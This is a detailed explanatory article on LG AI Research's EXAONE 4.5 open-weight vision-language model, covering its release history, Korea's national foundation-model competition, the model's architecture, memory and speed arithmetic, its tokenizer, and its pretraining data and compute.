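# EXAONE 4.5: LG AI Research's first open-weight vision-language model

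## Background: LG's models from 2021 to March 2026

EXAONE 4.5 is a model from LG AI Research, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the South Korean conglomerate LG. It takes text and images as input and answers in text. It has 33 billion parameters and a context length of 262,144 tokens. LG released it on 9 April 2026 under a licence that allows research and teaching but forbids commercial use. The headline result in LG AI Research's press release, *LG Reveals Next-Gen Multimodal AI 'EXAONE 4.5'* (2026), was an average of 77.3 on five tests of visual reasoning in science and mathematics. On the same tests, LG listed 74.6 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

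### What a vision-language model is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, calculates which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the text and repeats. A vision-language model also has a vision encoder, which converts patches of an image into tokens that the language part can use. The model then processes the image and the question as a single sequence. A user can, for example, give it a scanned balance sheet and ask for the total in the third column.

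Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough guide to what the model can do and how much memory and computation it needs. At two bytes each, 33 billion parameters take up about 66 gigabytes of memory before the model processes any input. EXAONE 4.5 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can be very large and still use fairly little computation per token.

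Attention is the calculation that relates tokens to one another. For each token, the model computes a weight for every earlier token and blends in information according to those weights. This is how it can connect a pronoun to the noun it stands for. The number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, reaching about 34 billion at 262,144 tokens. To reduce the computation, LG's recent models use a hybrid design in which some layers compare each token only with nearby tokens and others compare it with all earlier ones.

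The context length is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. LG also writes 262,144 as 256K, because it is 256 times 1,024. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally* put 260,000 tokens at more than 400 A4 pages for K-EXAONE, a larger LG model with a similar limit. Images also count toward the limit, and higher-resolution images produce more tokens.

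Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the developer runs large amounts of text (and images, for a vision-language model) through the model and adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions. It usually starts with examples of good answers and then moves to reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before the answer. This tends to help on hard problems but uses many more tokens.

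Developers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A score means little without scores from other models, called baselines, which the developer usually chooses. The Investor, a Korean business news site, noted in its report on the April release that GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both mid-tier models in their companies' ranges, and that LG had measured some of the published figures itself.

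An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own machines. The term does not imply that the training data is public or that the model may be used for any purpose. LG and the Korean press have often called EXAONE releases "open source", which suggests more freedom than the EXAONE 4.5 licence gives.

### From EXAONE 1.0 to EXAONE 4.0

LG set up LG AI Research in December 2020. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG shows off latest Exaone AI* (2025), the laboratory resulted from a decision by LG's chairman, Koo Kwang-mo, to invest in AI, biotechnology and clean technology. In May 2021 LG announced that it would spend 100 billion won on computing over three years and launch a model with 600 billion parameters by the end of the year.

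LG unveiled EXAONE, short for "Expert AI for Everyone", on 14 December 2021. In its account of the launch, LG AI Research (2021) listed finished versions of up to 175 billion parameters and a 300-billion-parameter version still in training. KED Global's *LG unveils multimodal ‘supergiant AI’ with unprecedented parameters* gave the model's size as 300 billion, as did LG (2024).

EXAONE 1.0 was already multimodal. LG trained it on text and 250 million images, and an algorithm named L-Verse wrote captions for images and generated images from descriptions. EXAONE 4.5 cannot generate images. EXAONE 2.0 followed in July 2023 and also generated both language and images, as The Asia Business Daily's *Multimodal Model Trained on Both Language and Images* (2023) reported. LG raised the number of training images to 350 million and let customers choose a language, vision or multimodal version.

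LG did not release the weights of either model. In August 2024 it released the weights of EXAONE 3.0, a text-only model that LG describes as the first open-weight model from Korea. EXAONE 3.5 followed in December 2024, in sizes of 2.4, 7.8 and 32 billion parameters. Early in 2025 LG released EXAONE Deep, which came in the same three sizes and was specialised for reasoning. TechPowerUp reported that the largest scored 90.0 on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025, combined the two lines in one model, with a non-reasoning mode for everyday tasks and a reasoning mode for difficult ones. LG later attached a vision encoder to the 32-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 4.0 to make EXAONE 4.5.

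On 22 July 2025, at its annual Talk Concert in Seoul, LG first showed a vision version of EXAONE 4.0. LG AI Research wrote in its account of the event, *AI for industrial sites evolves into the EXAONE Ecosystem!*, that EXAONE 4.0 VL could interpret tables, charts and infographics and had the world's best score on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. Korea JoongAng Daily described a demonstration there in which LG staff gave EXAONE an International Energy Agency report on the Strait of Hormuz and asked how much oil reached Korea and Japan through it. The figures appeared only in a colour-coded graphic, and EXAONE answered 4.2 million barrels a day. LG chose this single example for a stage show, so it is weak evidence of general ability, but it does show that LG had a working vision-language model nine months before EXAONE 4.5.

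Jongmin Lee, a member of the team, wrote in *Exaone 4.0 VL* (2025) that the model had 32 billion parameters and that LG had carried out every stage of its training in-house. Lee also wrote that the team had "released" the model at the event and that a technical report would follow soon. If LG's later statements are right, "released" must have meant "presented", because the company's blog post on EXAONE 4.5 is titled *LG's first publicly released Vision Language Model, EXAONE 4.5*. It is unclear how much of the 2025 model went into EXAONE 4.5. LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026) goes straight from EXAONE 4.0 to EXAONE 4.5 in its introduction, without mentioning the vision version.

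LG calls EXAONE 4.5 its first open-weight vision-language model. The company had built multimodal models since 2021 and open-weight models since 2024, but no general-purpose EXAONE model had been both before April 2026.

| Model | Unveiled | Handles images | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 1.0 | December 2021 | Yes, input and output | No |
| EXAONE 2.0 | July 2023 | Yes, input and output | No |
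| EXAONE 3.0 | August 2024 | No | Yes |
| EXAONE 3.5 | December 2024 | No | Yes |
| EXAONE Deep | Early 2025 | No | Yes |
| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | No | Yes |
| EXAONE 4.0 VL | July 2025 | Yes, input only | No |
| K-EXAONE | December 2025 to January 2026 | No | Yes |
| EXAONE 4.5 | April 2026 | Yes, input only | Yes |

### The government's competition and K-EXAONE

K-EXAONE belongs to a separate line, which LG builds for the South Korean government's Proprietary AI Foundation Model project. A foundation model is a large general model that others can adapt to particular uses, and the project aims to develop strong ones that do not depend on foreign companies. On 4 August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*,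 the government would supply data, computing power and help with recruitment. LG's share of the computing power in the first year would be either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. Each team would also get 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. The teams would be reviewed every six months, and one would be eliminated each time.

The Investor put the total budget at roughly 530 billion won ($358 million), while The Korea Times (2025) reported about 200 billion won for chips, data and staff, which may cover a shorter period. The ministry originally planned to narrow the field to two teams in 2027. In January 2026 it moved that date up to the end of 2026, with support for the two teams continuing through 2027.

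LG's entry, K-EXAONE, is a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, of which it uses about 23 billion for each token. Lee Jin-sik, who leads the EXAONE Lab, told The Korea Times that the team had used only about half of its available training data and regarded the model as a starting point (*LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results*). K-EXAONE ranked first on 10 of the project's 13 common benchmarks, with an average score of 72.

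The ministry announced the first-round results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten outside specialists for 35, and 49 users with a background in AI for 25. LG came first with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). It took all 25 user points, 31.6 from the specialists and 33.6 on benchmarks. On the benchmarks, it got full marks on the tests tailored to each team's own targets and 9.2 out of 10 on those of a government agency. It scored 14.4 out of 20 on the 13 common tests, the same 72 per cent as the average above. These widely used international tests accounted for 5.6 of the 9.8 points LG lost overall.

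Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister responsible for the project, had run LG AI Research before taking office. Specialists and users from outside the ministry awarded 60 of the 100 points.

The ministry eliminated two teams instead of the expected one. NC AI missed a benchmark threshold. Naver Cloud was eliminated because it had taken video and audio encoders from an existing open model and used their weights unchanged. In the ministry's briefing, which Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reproduced, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung accepted that developers commonly borrow encoders. The problem was that Naver had left the weights frozen, while the project requires each team to start from fresh weights and do the training itself. Naver argued that the encoders were a small part of its system, but too late to affect the decision. The ministry later admitted Motif Technologies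 as a fourth team for the second round.

The project's rule thus gives any team that wants to add vision to its entry good reason to train its own vision encoder. LG did so for EXAONE 4.5, although that model was never an entry in the competition. Its stated reason in the *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* is that existing encoders did not meet its needs for scale and efficiency.

### The announcement in Barcelona and LG's purpose

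LG announced EXAONE 4.5 in advance at a press briefing in Barcelona on 1 March 2026, the day before the Mobile World Congress trade fair opened. According to The Investor (2026), Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, promised a vision-language model in the first half of the year and said it continued the work on EXAONE 1.0. Lim also said EXAONE performed comparably to OpenAI's models. The evidence was a ranking by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis that placed LG seventh with 32 points and OpenAI sixth with 33. The ranking covers only open-weight models, so it excludes OpenAI's stronger closed models.

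LG also said at the briefing that the model was nearly complete and that the company was designing the vision encoder itself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus and AI Research Institute Join Forces to Create AI* (2026). Jang (2026), in *LG to Unveil ‘Exaone 4.5’ in First Half of Year*, quoted Lim's claim there that the model would outperform every open-weight model of similar size, and reported LG's plan to use later versions as the "brain" of KAPEX, a Korean humanoid robot. The April results did not support Lim's claim. In LG's own tables, the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores higher on the vision tests.

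The government project's timetable helps to explain why LG released a second, smaller model. Digital Today reported in March that K-EXAONE would concentrate on language until the second evaluation and add images afterwards. In its April press release, LG AI Research called EXAONE 4.5 a "stepping stone" towards that expansion, which it planned to speed up once the project's third phase was confirmed. LG passed the second round in August 2026. Working on a 33-billion-parameter model before then let the company train an encoder, assemble image data and find problems without disturbing the model its place in the competition depended on. LG does not state this last point, but it fits the sequence of events.

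In the technical report, LG looks beyond K-EXAONE and describes EXAONE 4.5 as groundwork for vision-language-action models, which would control equipment as well as describe what a camera sees. For the nearer term, it lists checking products for defects on an assembly line and comparing engineering drawings with manuals.

EXAONE 4.5 is only partial preparation for training K-EXAONE on images. The two models share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and LG can reuse its image data and its experience with the encoder. But EXAONE 4.5 is dense, while K-EXAONE is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts. Success with EXAONE 4.5 therefore does not settle how image training will go in K-EXAONE. LG often points out that EXAONE 4.5 is a seventh of K-EXAONE's size, but it uses about 32 billion parameters for each text token, against K-EXAONE's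 23 billion.

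## How the model is built

EXAONE 4.5 joins a new vision encoder of 1.2 billion parameters to the 32-billion-parameter language model of EXAONE 4.0. A small network called a projector converts the encoder's output into vectors (lists of numbers) like those the language model uses for its tokens. LG also took a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary and a module that generates answers faster from K-EXAONE. The encoder is the only large part that LG had not used in an earlier open-weight model.

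### From pixels to tokens

EXAONE 4.5 processes pictures at native resolution, so each one keeps its shape and nearly its full size. Some vision models instead resize every picture to the same fixed square, which blurs small print. The architecture diagram in the *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* shows a request to describe two pictures, one of them 480 pixels wide and 1,000 high.

The software divides the picture into patches 14 pixels square, and the model later merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token covering 28 by 28 pixels. These sizes are default settings listed in *EXAONE 4.5*, LG AI Research's documentation page in Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for loading and running models. Not every default matches the released model. The default output vector has 3,584 numbers, but the language model needs 5,120. For LG's first example picture, the patch sizes do give the right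 token count. Rounding to multiples of 28 makes the picture 476 by 1,008 pixels, or 17 by 36 tokens, which matches LG's figure of 612. For the second picture, apparently 800 by 500 pixels, the same rule gives 522 tokens, but LG's figure is 510.

An A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch measures about 1,240 by 1,754 pixels and would take 2,772 tokens. The context window would fit 94 such pages. Because very large images slow training, LG capped the training resolution at a level it considers common in practice, but it has not published the cap.

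For the first picture, 2,448 patches enter the encoder, which turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to combine information from different patches, so the encoder can combine the two halves of a digit cut by the edge of a patch. To limit computation, most layers compare a patch only with others in the same small window of the picture. By default, four of the 32 layers compare patches across the whole image.

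This layout follows a published pattern, though LG trained its own weights from scratch. LG helped write the code that added the model to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. llama.cpp's *Add EXAONE 4.5 implementations* sends the model's images through a path in the style of Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier vision-language model from Alibaba.

The projector merges each block of four encoder vectors into one vector of 5,120 numbers. The software inserts the resulting 612 vectors into the user's question, between markers for the start and end of the image. The language model then processes them like any other tokens and writes its answer one token at a time.

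### The case for a larger encoder

In the *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report*, LG argues that simply cutting the number of image tokens discards detail and spatial information. It contrasts its billion-parameter encoder with earlier designs that use encoders of around 600 million parameters, and argues that the larger encoder lets the model keep a rich description of the image without cutting as many tokens.

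The argument is plausible but incomplete. Patch size and merging set the number of tokens, regardless of the encoder's size. A larger encoder can put more useful information into each token. LG has not published a comparison of a small and a large encoder in the same model, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra parameters contributed.

The vision encoder adds fairly little compute. It processes four patches for every image token that reaches the language model. Leaving attention aside, that takes 4 × 1.29 billion, or about 5.2 billion, parameter operations per image token, compared with 31.7 billion in the language model. The encoder therefore adds about 16 per cent to the compute needed to read an image, and one half the size would add about 8 per cent.

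The encoder also needs to represent where each patch lies. Attention by itself ignores order, so without further information a shuffled picture would look the same as the original. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) solves this by rotation. Before the model compares two tokens, it takes the numbers in their vectors in pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane and turns it through an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, the comparison of a vector q at position m with a vector k at position n satisfies

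R(m)q · R(n)k = q · R(n − m)k

so the result depends on the distance between the two positions and not on where they fall in the text.

A single position number gives misleading distances in an image. The example picture is 34 patches wide, so numbering the patches row by row would put a patch one step from its right-hand neighbour but 34 steps from the patch directly below it. Two-dimensional RoPE gives each patch a row number and a column number, and usually rotates half of the pairs by the row number and half by the column number. The patch below is then one row and no columns away. This matters for tables, where a number's meaning depends as much on the heading above it as on the label beside it.

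### Grouped-query attention

In an attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It compares the current token's query with the other tokens' keys to get attention weights, then uses those weights to blend the values. Many units called heads do this in parallel, and they can pick up different relationships between tokens.

While EXAONE 4.5 writes an answer, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. With long inputs, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. LG AI Research's model card lists 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer of the language model, so five query heads share each set, and the cache is a fifth of the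 size it would be with 40 sets.

LG also uses grouped-query attention in the vision encoder, where the benefit is less obvious. It reduces the number of keys and values the encoder has to compute and move. With the default 16 query heads and 8 key-value heads, each layer computes 32 vectors per patch instead of 48. Every query head still makes all its comparisons, and there is no cache to shrink because the encoder processes all patches at once instead of generating tokens one by one. LG AI Research says in its blog post that it also chose the method because the common programs for running models already have fast code for it. LG has published no timings for the encoder with and without grouped-query attention.

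### Three local layers, then a global one

The language model has 64 layers in 16 identical blocks. Each block has three sliding-window layers, where a token can draw only on the most recent 4,096 tokens, and one global layer, where it can draw on all earlier tokens. At the full context length, a sliding-window layer makes about 1.1 billion comparisons per head and a global layer makes 34 billion. The whole model therefore makes roughly 27 per cent as many comparisons as it would if every layer were global.

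This pattern comes from the earlier language model described in LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.0* (2025). EXAONE 3.5 used global attention in every layer. LG switched to the mixture after other developers found that a minority of global layers was enough for good results on long texts, and it chose a fairly wide window of 4,096 tokens to protect performance on short ones. LG later used a window of only 128 tokens in the model described in its *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026). EXAONE 4.5 came out after that model but kept the wide window of the language model it builds on.

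Like EXAONE 4.0, EXAONE 4.5 also normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward step, along with the queries and keys. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a network within a stable range. Most models normalise the input to each step instead, which makes training stable, but the variance of the outputs grows with depth and some of the deepest layers contribute little. LG AI Research found that EXAONE's approach gave better results, though it requires more computation.

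The language model applies rotary position embedding (RoPE) only in its 48 sliding-window layers. According to the model card, the global layers use no rotary embedding. The *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* appears to conflict with this when it says the model "retains standard 1D RoPE", but the two are consistent if "1D" only marks the contrast with the encoder. The layer split is confirmed by the code for DeepSpeed, an open-source library for training and running large models. *Add EXAONE 4.5 model support for Inference V2* follows the reference behaviour, with RoPE in the sliding-window layers and no position embedding in the global ones. It also notes that DeepSpeed's existing code for EXAONE 4.0 wrongly applied RoPE in every layer.

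LG left position encoding out of the global layers to keep the model from developing a bias towards particular lengths. A model with RoPE in every layer learns from the distances in its training data and may handle longer ones badly. The global layers still have some information about order, because tokens cannot attend to later ones and the sliding-window layers have already encoded local order in the vectors.

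*Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) also contains evidence for combining sliding-window attention with global attention that has no position embedding. It compares models pretrained on short texts and tested on longer ones. A model with equal parts of these two types averaged 19.7 on the longer inputs, while one with equal parts RoPE and no position embedding averaged 0.1. The experiment combined the types within each layer, whereas LG alternates between layers, so it supports the general idea but not LG's exact design.

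With one-dimensional RoPE, the language model encodes the position of each of the 612 image tokens only as a place in a single sequence, where vertically adjacent tokens are 17 positions apart. Any information about rows and columns has to come from what the encoder has already put in the token vectors. LG accepted this to stay compatible with what the language model had already learned about position in text.

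### Memory for a full-length input

The published dimensions are enough to work out how much memory the cache needs. Each of the 8 key-value heads stores a key and a value of 128 numbers per token, and each number takes two bytes at 16-bit precision:

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes, or 4 KiB, per token and layer.

At 262,144 tokens, each global layer therefore needs exactly 1 GiB (a gibibyte, about 7 per cent more than a gigabyte), and the 16 global layers need 16 GiB. A sliding-window layer keeps only the latest 4,096 tokens, which take 16 MiB, so the 48 sliding-window layers need 0.75 GiB in total.

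| At 262,144 tokens | EXAONE 4.5 | If all 64 layers were global |
|---|---|---|
| Cache, global layers | 16 GiB | 64 GiB |
| Cache, sliding-window layers | 0.75 GiB | None |
| Cache in gigabytes | 18 GB | 69 GB |
| Weights, 33 billion at two bytes | 66 GB | 66 GB |
| Total | 84 GB | 135 GB |

LG AI Research states in the model card that a single H200, an Nvidia processor with 141 GB of memory, can serve the model at its full context length. The claim holds, with more than 50 GB left for intermediate results and other requests. The model would barely have fit if all 64 layers had been global. The memory saving depends on software that discards old tokens in the sliding-window layers. K-EXAONE's narrower window would have made little difference here, since the sliding-window layers account for less than 5% of the cache. A narrower window helps more when a server handles many short conversations.

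The weights probably take up closer to 69 GB. LG gives the language model 31.7 billion parameters, which matches a count from its published dimensions only if the vocabulary table is counted once. The released files contain two such tables, one for reading input tokens and one for choosing output tokens. Adding the second table (0.8 billion) and the module for faster output (0.5 billion) brings the whole model to about 34.3 billion parameters. *EXAONE 4.5 33B MXFP4*, by a user named haanjack, lists the original weights at 64 GB, which agrees with this count if the unit is gibibytes. With 69 GB of weights, a full-length input would need about 87 GB in total, still well within an H200's memory.

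LG's alternative is four 40 GB A100 processors, for 160 GB in total. The DeepSpeed developers loaded the model on a single 80 GB A100, but that processor cannot also hold a full-length cache. Compressed versions are available for smaller machines. haanjack reduced the weights to 20 GB by storing most of them in four bits instead of 16, but had not yet measured the effect on accuracy. LG AI Research also offers a four-bit version, *EXAONE 4.5 33B AWQ*.

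Even when the model fits in memory, the time needed to read its weights limits its speed. To write one token, the processor has to read nearly all the language model's weights, about 63 GB. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes a second, which allows at most 75 such passes a second. Servers group requests together so that several users can share a pass. In *EXAONE-4.5 Support*, Nvidia's yechank-nvidia (2026) published measurements for requests with a 512-by-512-pixel image, 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. On H200s, eight simultaneous users received 131 tokens a second each, and 128 users received 63 each. Total output rose from 989 to 6,427 tokens a second.

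131 is above the limit of 75 for one H200 processor generating one token per pass, so the test must have used more than one processor, generated more than one token per pass, or both. The example command posted with the results uses two processors, as do LG's commands in the model card.

### Multi-token prediction

EXAONE 4.5 generates text faster by using multi-token prediction, which lets each pass yield several tokens. A small extra layer of about 0.5 billion parameters, taken from K-EXAONE, drafts the next few tokens. The full model then processes all the drafts in one pass and calculates which token it would have generated at each position. This takes little more time than generating one token, because most of the time goes to reading the weights from memory, and each pass reads them only once.

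The software checks the drafts in order. When the model always writes its most likely token, the software accepts a draft if it matches that token. At the first mismatch, it discards the remaining drafts and uses the full model's token instead. If it accepts every draft, the same pass of the full model supplies one more token. When the model samples tokens by probability, the standard rule is to accept a draft with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the full model's probability for that token and q is the drafting layer's. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the tokens to which the full model gave a higher probability than the drafting layer did. With this correction, the output follows the same distribution as if the full model had written every token itself.

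In LG's example command for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the layer drafts three tokens at a time. Suppose each draft passes with probability a, provided the ones before it have passed. One token is certain, a second comes with probability a, a third with a² and a fourth with a³. The average yield of a pass is

1 + a + a² + a³.

If a is 0.4 this gives 1.6 tokens, at 0.6 it gives 2.2, and at 0.8 nearly 3.

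LG AI Research says in its blog post that drafting makes the model more than 1.5 times as fast as writing one token at a time. The formula leaves out the extra work of drafting. Each draft uses the extra layer and the output table, which together have about 1.3 billion parameters, so three drafts add about 12 per cent to the weights the processor must read. With this included, a speed-up of 1.5 needs an average yield of about 1.7 tokens, which corresponds to an acceptance probability of roughly 0.43.

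That requirement is modest, so LG's claim is believable for a lightly loaded server, though LG has not published acceptance rates that would confirm it. The formula also somewhat overestimates the gain, because LG trained the module in K-EXAONE to predict only one extra token. To draft three, the software has to run such a module repeatedly on its own output, and later drafts will tend to be worse. The gain shrinks further on a busy server, where the processor is short of computing capacity and wastes some of it on rejected drafts.

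LG AI Research gave almost the same figure, about 1.5 times, for K-EXAONE. A dense model should benefit more, other things being equal. In a mixture-of-experts model, each drafted token may need different experts, so checking several tokens means reading more weights. LG switched multi-token prediction off for its benchmark tests, so the published scores do not depend on it.

### The tokenizer

The K-EXAONE tokenizer has a vocabulary of 153,600 entries, 50 per cent more than the 102,400 of EXAONE 4.0. LG kept the most frequent 70 per cent of the old entries and used the remaining space for science, code and more languages. About a fifth of the new vocabulary consists of "superwords", common sequences of words that the tokenizer stores as a single token. Half of the superwords are Korean, a third are English and the rest are in other languages.

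LG also changed how the tokenizer standardises characters. The old method replaced some special characters with plain ones, so x² became x2. The new one keeps superscripts and subscripts, which matters because LG promotes the model for mathematics and technical documents.

According to LG AI Research, each token now covers about 30 per cent more text on average. Text that used to take 100 tokens now takes about 77, so the model needs fewer forward passes to write it. The context length of 262,144 tokens now holds about as much text as 341,000 of the old tokens did. The change doesn't affect the number of tokens an image takes, which depends only on the image's size.

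A language model stores a learned vector for every entry in its vocabulary, so replacing its tokenizer means creating vectors for the new entries. If LG kept 70 per cent of the old entries, about 82,000 of the 153,600 are new, and EXAONE 4.0 had no vectors for them. Developers often set each new vector to the average of the vectors for the old tokens that spelled the same text, then continue training. The *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* does not describe LG's method.

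LG describes the language model's origin inconsistently. In the text, it describes adding an encoder to the EXAONE 4.0 base model, but in its diagram LG labels the language part "From Scratch". The label probably means only that LG trained the model itself at some point, since the 510 billion text tokens it lists for pretraining EXAONE 4.5 are under 4 per cent of the 14 trillion it used for EXAONE 4.0. There may have been an intermediate version of EXAONE 4.0, already adapted to the new vocabulary, that LG has not described.

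## Pretraining on images and text

LG first trained the vision encoder separately, then connected it to the language model and trained the whole network on 1.155 trillion tokens of images and text, in two stages. LG calls the process "native multimodal pretraining", but this doesn't fit well with how other researchers use the term, because the language model had already been trained at length on text alone.

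### Training the encoder to write captions

A new vision encoder starts with random parameters and must be trained to recognize what is in a picture. The usual method has been contrastive learning, which OpenAI's CLIP model made popular. The developer runs images through one encoder and their captions through another, then adjusts both so that each image's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. This teaches the image encoder to tell a cat from a dog, but it is less effective for teaching it to read the small print on a label, because matching an image to its caption usually doesn't require the small print.

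LG used an autoregressive objective instead, in which a model predicts a text one token at a time. The *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* gives OpenVision 2 as the inspiration. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenVision 2*, dropped the caption encoder and the contrastive comparison altogether. Their vision encoder turns an image into tokens, and a text decoder has to write the caption from them. For visual tokens v and a caption of tokens c₁ to c_T, training minimises

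L = −Σ log p(c_t | v, c₁, …, c_{t−1}).

The correction for each badly predicted word passes back through the decoder into the encoder, so the encoder gets better at capturing the details that captions mention. This setup resembles a small vision-language model, and LG says it chose the method because of this similarity to the final architecture.

Liu and colleagues also hide about two-thirds of the visual tokens, chosen at random, from the decoder. This saves computation and improved the encoder. When the decoder saw every token, the resulting model scored 53.8 on TextVQA, a test of questions about text in photographs, and 254 on the text-recognition test OCRBench. When it saw 35 per cent of them, the model scored 56.9 and 291. The researchers attribute the improvement to each remaining token having to carry more information. The quality of the captions mattered at least as much. Training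 on the raw descriptions that websites attach to their pictures gave scores of 51.8 and 238, while captions written by a vision-language model gave the same 56.9 and 291.

The first version of OpenVision used contrastive and captioning objectives together. The main advantage of captioning alone is shorter training. It cut the training time of a 304-million-parameter encoder from 83 hours to 57, with roughly the same results.

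The largest OpenVision 2 encoder has 1.01 billion parameters, not far from LG's 1.29 billion, so its results are relevant to LG's argument for a large encoder. With images 224 pixels square, it scored 60.2 on TextVQA, the same as an encoder of 632 million parameters, and the two were within two points on OCRBench. In a second test set-up, the larger encoder led by 0.9 points on TextVQA and tied on OCRBench. Doubling the width and height of the images helped far more, raising the smaller encoder's score from 60.2 to 65.6 on TextVQA and from 340 to 416 on OCRBench. EXAONE 4.5 has both a large encoder and near-full resolution, and on this evidence the resolution probably contributes more to its ability to read text.

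LG has not published how many images it used to train the encoder, who or what wrote the captions, or whether it hid any tokens.

### Two stages with every part in training

In both joint stages, LG updated all the parameters of the encoder, the projector and the language model. A common alternative is to freeze the language model at first and train only the projector. Freezing preserves the language model's ability with text, but the projector then has to produce image vectors that suit a network that cannot adapt to them. LG's approach lets the language model adapt, but the model may lose some of what it learned earlier.

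| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 420 billion | 225 billion | 645 billion |
| Text tokens | 400 billion | 110 billion | 510 billion |
| Image share | 51% | 67% | 56% |
| Sequence length | 8K | 8K | |
| Operations, by LG's count | 1.57 × 10²³ | 6.43 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²³ |

Stage 1 taught the model to connect images with text, using captioned images, web pages with pictures, documents and text-recognition samples. In stage 2, LG cut the share of general images and added more documents, text-recognition samples and exercises in locating objects, along with material on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

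To limit forgetting, LG mixed in text-only data from K-EXAONE, including some it had prepared for that model's post-training. LG also used the text to broaden language support and teach reasoning. EXAONE 4.0 officially supported Korean, English and Spanish, and EXAONE 4.5 adds German, Japanese and Vietnamese, which LG had introduced with K-EXAONE. In the K-EXAONE data, LG had also added written-out reasoning to ordinary documents so that a model would train on step-by-step inference before post-training.

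The new data moved the model's knowledge cutoff forward by only one month. LG AI Research gave November 2024 as the cutoff for EXAONE 4.0, and its model card for EXAONE 4.5, *EXAONE 4.5 33B*, lists December 2024, sixteen months before the release.

EXAONE 4.5 was probably not trained to predict image tokens. It produces only text, so the natural objective is to predict the text tokens and use the image tokens as context. LG doesn't specify its loss function, but if it used this objective, at most 510 billion of the 1.155 trillion tokens were prediction targets.

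Each training sequence held up to 8K (8,192) tokens. A scanned A4 page takes 2,772 tokens, so only two fit in a sequence. Unless LG's cap on image resolution shrank the pages, the model was not trained to compare three full scans in these stages. LG trained the model on longer inputs during fine-tuning.

### Recomputing the training cost

*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, gives the standard approximation for training compute:

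operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of six. With 32 billion parameters, the rule gives

stage 1: 6 × 32 billion × 820 billion = 1.57 × 10²³

stage 2: 6 × 32 billion × 335 billion = 6.43 × 10²².

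Both results match LG's figures to every published digit, which indicates what LG counted. The image tokens must be the merged ones that reach the language model, since the rule applies all 32 billion parameters to each one. The text tokens must include captions and transcriptions, because the two rows account for the whole sum.

LG's compute total leaves out the vision encoder's operations. At four patches per image token, these come to 6 × 4 × 1.29 billion × 645 billion, or about 2 × 10²², in the joint stages, which would raise the total by 9 per cent. The total also leaves out the encoder's separate training, but that need not have taken much compute. The largest OpenVision 2 run used 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. At 256 patches per image, an encoder of LG's size would need about 2.5 × 10²² operations to train on that many pairs, not counting the text decoder.

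The same rule shows how small the multimodal training was beside what came before it. For the 14 trillion tokens of EXAONE 4.0's pretraining, it gives

6 × 32 billion × 14 trillion = 2.69 × 10²⁴,

again the figure that LG AI Research published. The two joint stages added about 8 per cent to this. Of the 15.2 trillion tokens in both pretraining runs together, image tokens make up 4 per cent. In absolute terms the joint stages cost slightly more than the 1.9 × 10²³ operations that *ÜberWeb* estimates for the pretraining of SmolLM3-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

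K-EXAONE took 1.52 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, by LG's count. EXAONE 4.0 and the joint stages of EXAONE 4.5 together took 2.9 × 10²⁴, nearly twice as many, because EXAONE 4.5, though smaller than K-EXAONE, uses more parameters per token and has trained on more tokens.

### What the training data contained

Most of the captioned images came with text in Korean and English. Web captions tend to be short and inaccurate, so LG had a model write longer ones and gave it any information that already accompanied the image to discourage it from making up details. When Liu and colleagues similarly gave their captioning model the original web description along with the image, the encoder trained on its captions gained 12 points on OCRBench but lost 0.4 on TextVQA. Good evidence supports replacing web captions with synthetic ones, but the benefit of adding the original description is less certain.

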